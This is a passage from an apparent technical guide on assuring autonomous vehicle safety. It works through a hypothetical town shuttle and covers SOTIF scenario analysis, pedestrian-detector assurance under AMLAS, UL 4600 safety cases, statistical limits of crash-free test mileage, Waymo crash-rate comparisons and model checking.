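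Testing and redesign move scenarios between the areas. If a test vehicle meets the person with the mattress and does not brake, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The developer then retrains the detector or restricts where the shuttle may drive. If new tests show that the shuttle brakes in time, the scenario moves to area 1. If a test reveals an unforeseen but harmless scenario, such as the carnival costume, that scenario moves from area 4 to area 1.

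These changes can also cause new failures. A detector that has learned to recognise people behind mattresses may start to miss people with umbrellas, so the developer has to repeat the old tests after every change.

A small area 3 can still be unsafe. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. One dangerous situation that occurs every morning can pose more risk than a thousand that each occur once in a decade.

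They also stress that a triggering condition and the situation in which it does harm may be correlated. Suppose low sun blinds the shuttle's camera during 2% of its operating hours, and children walk along the station road during 5%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1% of hours. But if the low sun comes mainly on winter mornings, when children walk to school, the two could coincide in nearly 2% of hours, making the risk almost twenty times higher.

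A developer can test each known scenario, but the evidence for unknown scenarios has to be statistical, and ISO 21448 does not specify how much is enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no limits on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Even counting these scenarios is difficult. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that neither ISO standard defines "hazardous behaviour". If the shuttle stops 20 centimetres from a child, one developer might count that as a success and another as a near miss. A reviewer should therefore ask for the developer's definition before looking at its results.

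### Assuring the pedestrian detector

The detector is a neural network, and neither standard explains in detail how to show that a network is good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI in road vehicles. According to the document, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements. It therefore concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project and leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

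ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing whole vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

Makers of robots and other machines have less guidance. ISO and IEC are writing a general specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, lists three uses that the specification will cover: AI as part of a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

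The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) goes into more practical detail. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which adds a part to the safety argument.

The developer first decides which part of the vehicle's safety depends on the network. The shuttle needs 18 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so the detector might have to find anyone in or near its path from at least 25 metres away. At this stage the requirement would be the same for any technology.

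The next stage is to turn this into requirements that engineers can measure on the network's output. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of locating a person to within 5 pixels and identifying anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They also call for robustness requirements, such as recognising people whatever their pose.

An accuracy of 0.93 could be excellent or dangerous, depending on how the misses are spread across images. If the network missed people at random in 7% of images, the chance of missing the same person in five images in a row would be 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million. But successive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses a child in a dark coat in one image will probably miss the same child in the next. In the worst case, it never detects 7% of people. The shuttle's developer therefore needs a requirement for whole encounters as well as for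 single images.

The third stage sets requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, relevant images are taken from the height of its own camera, and a complete set covers all the light and weather in its operational design domain (ODD). For accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest labelling each pedestrian's position at the point closest to the road. If a label marked the middle of a person pushing a pram, the network could learn to place the pram too far from the traffic. Their example of poor balance is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A pedestrian detector trained mostly on adults could similarly perform worse on children.

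The developer then trains the network and tests it during development. Verification follows, using data that had no influence on the training, much as in aviation's learning assurance. Finally, the developer installs the network in the vehicle and tests the two together. For example, a network that takes 0.3 seconds to process an image uses more than half of the shuttle's half-second reaction time, however accurate it is.

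AMLAS records as an explicit assumption that the vehicle-level requirements are correct. This is reasonable for a method that covers one component, but it means that even a flawless AMLAS argument would not have corrected the rule that let the shuttle pass parked cars at 40 km/h.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole method to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, and the safety case was large even though the team had chosen a minimal ODD. They found that negative examples, meaning images without a pedestrian, were especially limited because they came from the simulator, which contains only what someone has put into it. Real towns also contain objects that could be mistaken for pedestrians, such as statues, posters and coats on hangers.

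Another lesson was that the formula used to select the best of several trained networks involves a safety decision. The team has to agree on it because it sets how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one missed pedestrian. Borg and colleagues published the system and the full safety case, so others can check the argument. Their results apply to the simulator, not to real streets.

### What UL 4600 requires

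The American standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It specifies what a safety case must address but not how to build the vehicle, so it does not require a particular sensor or number of test kilometres. This third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

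Much of the standard consists of prompts, topics that the developer must address or, in many cases, may set aside if it gives a reason. A developer working through prompts about road users might realise that none of its tests include a wheelchair user. The prompts make it harder to omit a topic by accident, but a developer can still address one badly.

UL 4600 also treats risk more broadly than ISO 26262. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers tend to assess each hazard separately and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding the risks together. This can change the conclusion, because 200 hazards that would each kill someone once in 10,000 years would together cause a death every 50 years. UL 4600 also counts harm to animals, property and the environment. But it lets the developer define "safe" within the safety case. Koopman,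 who led the drafting of the standard, and Widen acknowledge that this gives the case's writers latitude. An assessor should therefore examine the definition before the evidence.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case, though the assessor need not come from an outside firm. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, tied to particular claims. If the shuttle's case claims that the detector nearly always finds pedestrians from 25 metres away, an indicator could be the share of encounters in which it finds them only at a shorter distance. A share above a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would show the developer that the claim was failing, even if nobody had been hurt.

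*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a similar approach for machinery. Functional safety standards list protective measures to be selected by integrity level, but these lists were not written for machine learning. The proposal would let a manufacturer choose its own measures and argue that they are sufficient. This suits mobile robots, for which no adequate list exists. But an inspector can check a list more quickly and consistently than an argument, so there is little reason to give up a good list where one exists, as for emergency stop buttons.

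### A small safety case for the shuttle

Developers often draw a safety case as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms explain how the writer divided a claim into smaller ones. Circles contain evidence, and ovals contain assumptions. Lines connect each claim to whatever supports it, so a reader can find claims that have no support. For a small case, a table can hold the same content.

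Suppose the developer has now limited the shuttle to 20 km/h beside parked cars. The developer's top claim is that, on the twelve approved streets and with the current software, the risk of a shuttle injuring a pedestrian by failing to brake in time is no higher than with a careful and competent bus driver. The developer splits this claim into parts, one for each possible reason for not braking in time, then compares the total risk with the bus driver's.

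| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle drives no faster than a careful driver would, given what it can see | Survey of sight lines on each street; speeds of local bus drivers; braking tests | The road allows braking at 5 metres per second squared in all permitted weather |
| The detector finds people early enough | Tests on verification images; track tests with dummies of several sizes | The images represent the people, light and weather on the twelve streets |
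| No single fault prevents braking | Analysis and tests to ASIL D, including tests with sensors switched off | The monitor and the main software share no sensor or power supply |
| Unforeseen hazardous situations are rare enough | Searches in simulation; a supervised trial on the twelve streets | The trial period was typical of the whole year |
| The remaining risks add up to no more than the bus driver's | Sum of the estimates above, compared with local injury records | The records include minor injuries |

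The last row is easy to forget, but without it the other four could all be true and the top claim still false, because nothing would connect them to the bus driver. The case also does not guarantee that the shuttle will never hit anyone. If a child steps out 4 metres ahead, a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h still hits the child at about 16 km/h.

A gap in the evidence about low winter sun would defeat this case. Suppose the station road runs south-east and the developer collected its images and ran its trial between April and September. On winter mornings, low sun shines straight into the camera while children walk to school. The images include no such mornings, so the second subclaim loses its support. The trial did not cover them either, so the fourth subclaim also loses its support. If the monitor relies on the same camera, the third fails too.

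The developer could resolve the doubt by collecting images in winter and adding a radar to the monitor, or by removing those hours from the ODD, but not by describing the summer tests at greater length.

### How safety cases go wrong

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a hazard that had been part of the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 but missed this hazard.

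In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry he led, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people working on the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for not doing its job properly. Independent assessment is therefore of little use if the assessor also assumes from the start that the system is safe.

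A reviewer can look for signs that the writers were arguing towards a fixed conclusion. One sign is a hazard that they closed without new evidence or a design change. Another is a safety case that never led to any change. If the shuttle's developer analysed every hazard on twelve busy streets and altered no speed, route or software, the reviewer should ask what result would have led to a change.

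Evidence from another ODD is harder to spot because it may be excellent evidence for a different claim. Suppose the developer reports 3 million km without an injury on a university campus. If only 1% of that distance was beside parked cars, the relevant experience is 30,000 km, which the town's fleet would drive in six days. The campus may also have had few children. A reviewer can find such gaps by comparing the conditions of each test with those in the claim it supports.

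Wrong assumptions are harder to notice, because nobody has to provide evidence for a sentence labelled as an assumption. The shuttle's safety case assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared. If wet cobbles allow only 3, the stopping distance from 20 km/h grows from 6 metres to 8. An afternoon of braking tests would show whether the assumption holds. For each assumption, a reviewer can ask who checked it, when, and how anyone would notice if it stopped being true.

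### Whether safety cases improve safety

Nobody has shown by a controlled comparison that requiring safety cases reduces accidents. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that evidence for their effectiveness was lacking. Her deeper objection was that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to notice what supports that conclusion and overlook what does not. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways a system could be unsafe.

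Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for their NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases, but much of the support for these claims came from experience and expert opinion. This evidence is weak because practitioners who have spent years writing safety cases have reasons to think well of them, and they rarely see how the same project would have gone without one.

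Accident statistics are hard to interpret too. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and replaced many detailed rules with general goals. Any later change in the accident rate could be due to one of these reforms or to better equipment. A small experiment would be more informative. Researchers could plant known flaws in a system's documentation, give some reviewers a structured argument and others only the test reports, and count the flaws each group finds.

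*Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, responds to bias. It keeps the structured argument but requires the argument's writers to search for defeaters (doubts that would overturn a claim) and record how they resolved each one. They may stop when no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Leveson's search for ways the system could be unsafe thus becomes part of the case.

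Assurance 2.0 also sets a stricter test for evidence, which has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of a test result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the shuttle's detector passes all 50 of its track tests in July. It would almost certainly have passed them whether or not it could cope with low winter sun, so the ratio is close to 1 and the results are almost no evidence that it can.

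This is a good answer to the objection about bias, but it rests on reasoning about how people judge evidence, not on a measured fall in accidents. It also depends on who looks for the doubts. A team with a launch date may record only the doubts it can already answer, and an assessor who has never visited the town may not think of others. The developer could invite people who know the streets to add their own, such as a local bus driver who uses the station road every January and would probably mention the sun.

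## Showing reliability with numbers

The last claim in the shuttle's safety case is that its remaining risk is no greater than a bus driver's. The most direct evidence would be the distance the fleet has driven without seriously injuring anyone, so the developer needs to know what distance would be enough to support the claim.

### From crash-free distance to a crash rate

If serious-injury crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the developer needs a crash-free distance that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of achieving. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so n is about 3/r. A fleet whose true rate is r or higher would fail this test at least 95% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% probability that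 this particular fleet's rate is below r.

Suppose the town wants fewer than one serious-injury crash per 10 million km. The developer then needs 30 million km without one, and the fleet drives 1.825 million km a year. If a crash happens along the way, the developer has to find the distance n at which a fleet with crash rate r would have only a 5% chance of one crash or none. Solving e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 4.74.

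| Serious-injury crashes | Distance needed | Time for 50 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km | 16 years |
| 1 | 47 million km | 26 years |
| 2 | 63 million km | 34 years |

The developer should fix the test distance in advance. If it plans to stop at 30 million km with no crashes but continue to 47 million after one crash, the fleet gets two chances to pass. For a fleet that crashes at exactly the forbidden rate, this raises the probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

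A fleet that is safe enough can also fail the test. Shuttles with a true rate of one serious crash per 20 million km, half the permitted rate, have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million km without one. After a first year with no serious crashes, the developer could claim only that the rate is below one per 610,000 km.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is far stricter, at fewer than one in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

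Butler and Finelli of NASA examined ways to shorten reliability testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The obvious way is to run many copies at once. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that 10,000 copies would still run for 114 years, on average, before the first failure.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program from an earlier experiment. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rare almost never causes a failure. Even if the system handled only one input a minute and tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation,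 finding the last bug would take 42 years.

Engineers can also write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The reliability calculation then requires the versions to fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish this at such low failure rates. Programmers working separately may well write versions that fail on the same difficult input.

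*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion for a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one of them alone, but the claims still fall well short of one in a billion.

Cars have an easier target because human drivers crash much more often than aircraft systems fail, but Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a vehicle is safe enough. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and showing that autonomous cars do no worse would take 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.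 Kalra and Paddock estimated that some goals would require hundreds of billions of miles, because a small improvement on human drivers takes far more driving to detect than a large one.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. But it covered most of that distance while running a public service, so most of the evidence came after the decision to deploy.

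### Starting with some confidence

Before a shuttle goes on the road, its developer has hazard analyses, track tests and component tests. Bayesian inference can combine the confidence these provide with the distance driven. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible crash rate, and an assessor who chooses a distribution for convenience can make the result too optimistic without noticing. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied a version of it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

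Suppose that before any driving in the town, the assessor has confidence θ that the shuttle's rate is no worse than ε, one serious crash per 100 million km. The developer still wants to show a rate below r, one per 10 million. In the least favourable case, the shuttle's rate is either exactly ε or only just worse than r. After n crash-free kilometres, confidence in the claim is then

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)]

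| Confidence before driving (θ) | Crash-free distance for 95% confidence | Time for 50 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million km | 18 years |
| 80% | 17 million km | 9.5 years |
| 90% | 8 million km | 4.5 years |
| 95% | None | None |

The required driving distance depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. At 50%, the method doesn't reduce the distance, and at 95% no driving is needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that prior confidence has to be fairly high before the method makes the distance feasible. One of the researchers behind it acknowledged in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

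An assessor should therefore spend more time on where the 90% came from than on the formula. The 90% must not come from the same kilometres, or the calculation counts them twice. Machine learning makes the 90% harder to justify because, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out, most established ways of gaining assurance do not work for it. The method is most helpful for a system with strong conventional evidence, which the shuttle's pedestrian detector lacks.

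Both this calculation and the simpler one treat each kilometre as an independent trial. But the shuttles pass the same parked cars dozens of times a day in the same light, so the fiftieth pass adds little evidence beyond the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Until the developer can show that the runs are close to independent, 30 million km on twelve streets is weaker evidence than the same distance spread over twelve thousand streets.

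### Counting smaller events

Minor crashes are much more common than serious ones, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. If the town's limit for crashes with any injury were one per 500,000 km, the fleet could show that it met the limit by driving for ten months without such a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained drivers aboard as enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events, but not in severe ones.

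Estimating serious crashes from minor ones assumes that both fall at the same rate, and Waymo's later figures suggest that they may not. Over 271.3 million miles, average human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries, 58 of them (nearly 6%) involving a serious injury or death. Waymo had about 180 crashes with injuries, and only three (less than 2%) were that severe. Extrapolating from its minor injuries would have overestimated the serious ones. The same method could underestimate serious crashes for a vehicle that rarely had minor scrapes but sometimes failed to detect pedestrians.

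### Sampling scenarios in simulation

Most kilometres are uneventful, so random road testing is inefficient. A developer can instead estimate how often each dangerous scenario occurs, test the system intensively in that scenario to estimate the probability of a crash, and multiply the two figures. Adding up the results for all scenarios gives the estimated crash rate.

Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars once every 50,000 km, and the developer wants this scenario to cause fewer than one serious crash per 100 million km. The shuttle must then fail in fewer than one encounter in 2,000. By the rule of 3/r, the developer needs 6,000 varied encounters without a failure. Meeting that many on the road would take 300 million km of driving, but a simulator could run them overnight.

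The saving depends on children stepping out only once every 50,000 km. If they step out every 10,000 km because the bays are next to a playground, the same test results support a limit only one-fifth as strict. The calculation also leaves out hazardous scenarios that are still unknown.

The simulator also needs a credibility assessment, as the UN rules require. More runs reduce random error but do not correct errors in the model. For example, a simulator that assumed dry-road braking would show a shuttle at 20 km/h stopping before it reached a child 7 metres ahead in every run, even if the real shuttle could not stop in that distance on wet cobbles.

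When the developer compares the simulator with track tests, it should choose tests that were not used to tune the simulator and that span the full range of conditions the claim covers. It should check the simulated cameras this way as well as the simulated brakes, because a clean computer image of a child may be much easier to recognise than a real one taken through a dirty lens.

### The record of driverless fleets

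Waymo has by far the longest published record. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They divided the number of crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA by the miles driven. They compared this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also split the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

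Waymo has continued to update the comparison. In its figures to June 2026, intersection collisions with injuries are 96% below the human benchmark, with 15 crashes against an expected 404 for average drivers. Rear-end collisions with injuries are only 48% below the benchmark, with 88 against an expected 169, and now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead of police records. Claims show who had to pay, so they come closer than crash counts to measuring crashes that the vehicle caused. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions in claims shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage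 and 90% for bodily injury, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the incidents they kept for analysis met that standard, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

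| Study | Driverless distance | Human comparison | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles | Police records, adjusted for unreported injury crashes and for district | 82% fewer crashes with injuries; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million miles | Police records for the same urban areas | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer with injuries |
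| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million miles | Liability insurance claims | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer bodily injury claims |

The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles injure far fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the same kinds of street. With three serious crashes in 437 million km, the fleet would also easily pass the town's test of one per 10 million km.

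That result is specific to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in early driverless operations in San Francisco, Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than the human benchmark, while those of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed significantly more often. So the town's developer cannot use another company's mileage as evidence for its own shuttle.

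Other operators have published too little data to judge. According to Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026. Even with no crashes, that distance would show only that its crash rate was below about 8 per million miles, which is about twice the human rate of 4 in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage figures by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators that report to NHTSA, but this comparison cannot show whether any operator crashes more or less often overall.

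### How fair the comparison is

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, using a benchmark of 6.7 injury crashes per million miles. The figures of Teoh and colleagues, whose benchmark is 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, give a 76% reduction. For all police-reportable crashes, their figures give a reduction of only 35%.

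Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. American estimates suggest that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure by a factor of about 1.5 to compensate. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because a quiet suburb is a poor comparison for a city centre. But the benchmark can change fivefold, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the crash count.

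Neither comparison fully matches the roads Waymo drove on with those human drivers used. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to cause less severe injuries, whoever is driving. Researchers cannot correct for the difference in speed limits because nobody has published mileage by speed limit.

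Another difference is that robotaxis often travel empty. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has fewer people to injure, but that cannot explain the whole reduction, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by 82% too. Empty miles still matter for policy, because if a town replaced buses with vehicles that drove twice as far to carry the same people, some of the benefit per mile would disappear.

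Researchers can also distort the comparison by counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for the robotaxi fleet. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so this makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues count vehicles on both sides.

The benchmark is also an average of all drivers, not the "competent and careful" human in the UN rules. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road, but only to test how its software avoids collisions.

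Finally, much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself, which must report crashes by law but publishes its mileage voluntarily. It would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to account for the whole 68% reduction, and outsiders would probably notice that. Unreported crashes are a greater concern for minor incidents than for injuries, which usually lead to police reports and insurance claims. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, which would allow the same check on every operator.

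### What is known about deaths

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its newest figures support that decision. At the human rate from the IIHS study, about six fatal crashes would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Waymo recorded three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Average drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

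The company also points to a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. But the study included only crashes that human drivers had, so it could not reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

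### When the software changes

The formula n = 3/r assumes that r stays constant, but a software update can change it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that, strictly, test driving supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If the shuttle's developer updates the software every four weeks, each version covers about 140,000 km, far short of 30 million.

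Waymo pools the crash data from all versions of its software. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers have long grouped different makers' emergency braking systems in the same way. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so much of the data comes from recent software. The pooled data are a fair measure of the fleet's effect on safety so far, but weaker evidence that next month's release will be safe. Waymo relies on separate tests to decide whether to release new software.

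To count the old version's mileage as evidence for the new one, the developer has to justify the claim that the new version is at least as safe. It can analyse which functions the change could affect, repeat the old tests and run the new software on recorded trips. An update to the next-stop screen may need little more than proof that the screen cannot interfere with the brakes, but a retrained pedestrian detector needs far more evidence. Recorded trips can show whether the detector still finds the same people, but not how the shuttle would interact with them, because a cyclist in a recording cannot react when the new version brakes earlier.

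Every update reduces confidence in the system's reliability. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 99% confident that the new one is no worse. In the least favourable case, confidence that the new version meets the target is only 94%. After thirteen such updates in a year, it could be as low as 82%. Restoring the lost confidence requires new driving and new tests.

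Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models, which use past improvement to predict future reliability, to 51 months of reports on when test drivers had taken over from Waymo's software. They found that the models could be a valuable planning aid if researchers checked and recalibrated the predictions. But even if past versions improved steadily, the next one could still have a serious new bug.

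Adding a street to the route raises the same problem as changing the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* examines how much weight insurers should give an existing mileage record when a fleet moves into new conditions.

### What an average can hide

Human drivers make different mistakes, but every shuttle runs the same software, so they can all make the same one. Suppose the fleet drives 2,000 km a year on the station road in low winter sun, and would seriously injure someone once every 20,000 km in those conditions. That would be one serious injury in ten years, or one per 18 million km of the fleet's total driving. The shuttles would meet the town's target of one per 10 million km, even though they would be 500 times as dangerous as the target allows when driving on that road in low sun.

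An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. For example, bus drivers might have injured 20 people over several years, including one wheelchair user, while the shuttles injured 8, including four wheelchair users. Total injuries would then be 60% lower, but the risk to wheelchair users would be four times as high.

Separate figures for each group are therefore essential, but they take longer to become reliable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was clearly lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. That figure was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record leaves less doubt, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where average drivers would have had 65.

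A small fleet drives too little for such patterns to show up in its own record. At 2,000 km a year, the shuttles would need 15,000 years to show that they met the town's target in low winter sun. Testing them on a closed station road for a few January mornings, with a child-sized dummy and a safety driver, could expose the failure before the service opened.

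## Using mathematical proof and runtime monitors as evidence

A few January mornings of testing would cover perhaps a few hundred encounters. A mathematical proof can cover every case that a model allows, but it applies to the real shuttle only as far as the model matches the shuttle. Some authorities already accept proofs. In aviation, DO-333 supplements DO-178C for software that developers check with formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways to specify and verify a system. According to Fisher and colleagues, the rail industry formally verifies only its most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking, because of the cost.

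### Searching every state of a model

Model checking needs a model of the system and a property that the system should have. A program then searches for a violation in every state the model can reach.

Suppose the developer wants to show that a faulty shuttle never drives around indefinitely. In words, whenever a fault prevents the shuttle from continuing its trip, it eventually reaches a minimal risk condition. In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, this is

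G(fault → F safe)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later moment".

A simple model could give the shuttle four modes (driving, looking for a space, pulling over and stopped) and three yes-or-no facts: whether it has a fault, whether the kerb is free and whether an operator has ordered a stop. That makes 32 possible states. The program starts from the state of a shuttle leaving the depot, finds every state it could reach in one step, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more. It then looks for a loop in which a faulty shuttle could stay forever without reaching safety.

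This model has such a loop. Each time the shuttle looks for a space, a delivery van is in the way, so the shuttle drives on. The program reports this sequence as a counterexample, and the developer can add a rule that the shuttle stops in its lane if it has looked for a space for 20 seconds. If a new search finds no counterexample, the property holds for every possible run of the model.

The formula still has a loophole because F sets no deadline, so a shuttle that drove on for an hour before stopping would satisfy it. Some temporal logics include time limits, but someone has to notice that the property needs one. The model can also be wrong. If the developer had assumed that the kerb was always free, the search would have found nothing. Fisher and colleagues call the method "garbage-in, garbage-out" and consider writing the model and the property the biggest obstacles to using it.

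Size is another limit, because adding 30 more yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of states by about a billion. Developers often use theorem proving instead for continuous quantities such as speed and distance. A person or an AI system writes a proof, and a small program checks every step. Theorem proving can cover infinitely many states, but it has traditionally required more expertise than any other method.

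### Three layers of decisions

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, so that developers can verify each layer with methods suited to it. The shuttle examples are hypothetical.

| Layer | What it does | Shuttle example | Ways to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to sensor readings | Keeps to its lane and brakes smoothly | Theorem proving, model checking of simplified models, checks during operation, testing |
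| Rules | Follows set rules in normal situations | Slows to 20 km/h beside parked cars | All of these, plus automated analysis of the code |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules do not fit | Crosses a solid line to pass a fallen tree | Model checking of the decision program, checks during operation, a little theorem proving |

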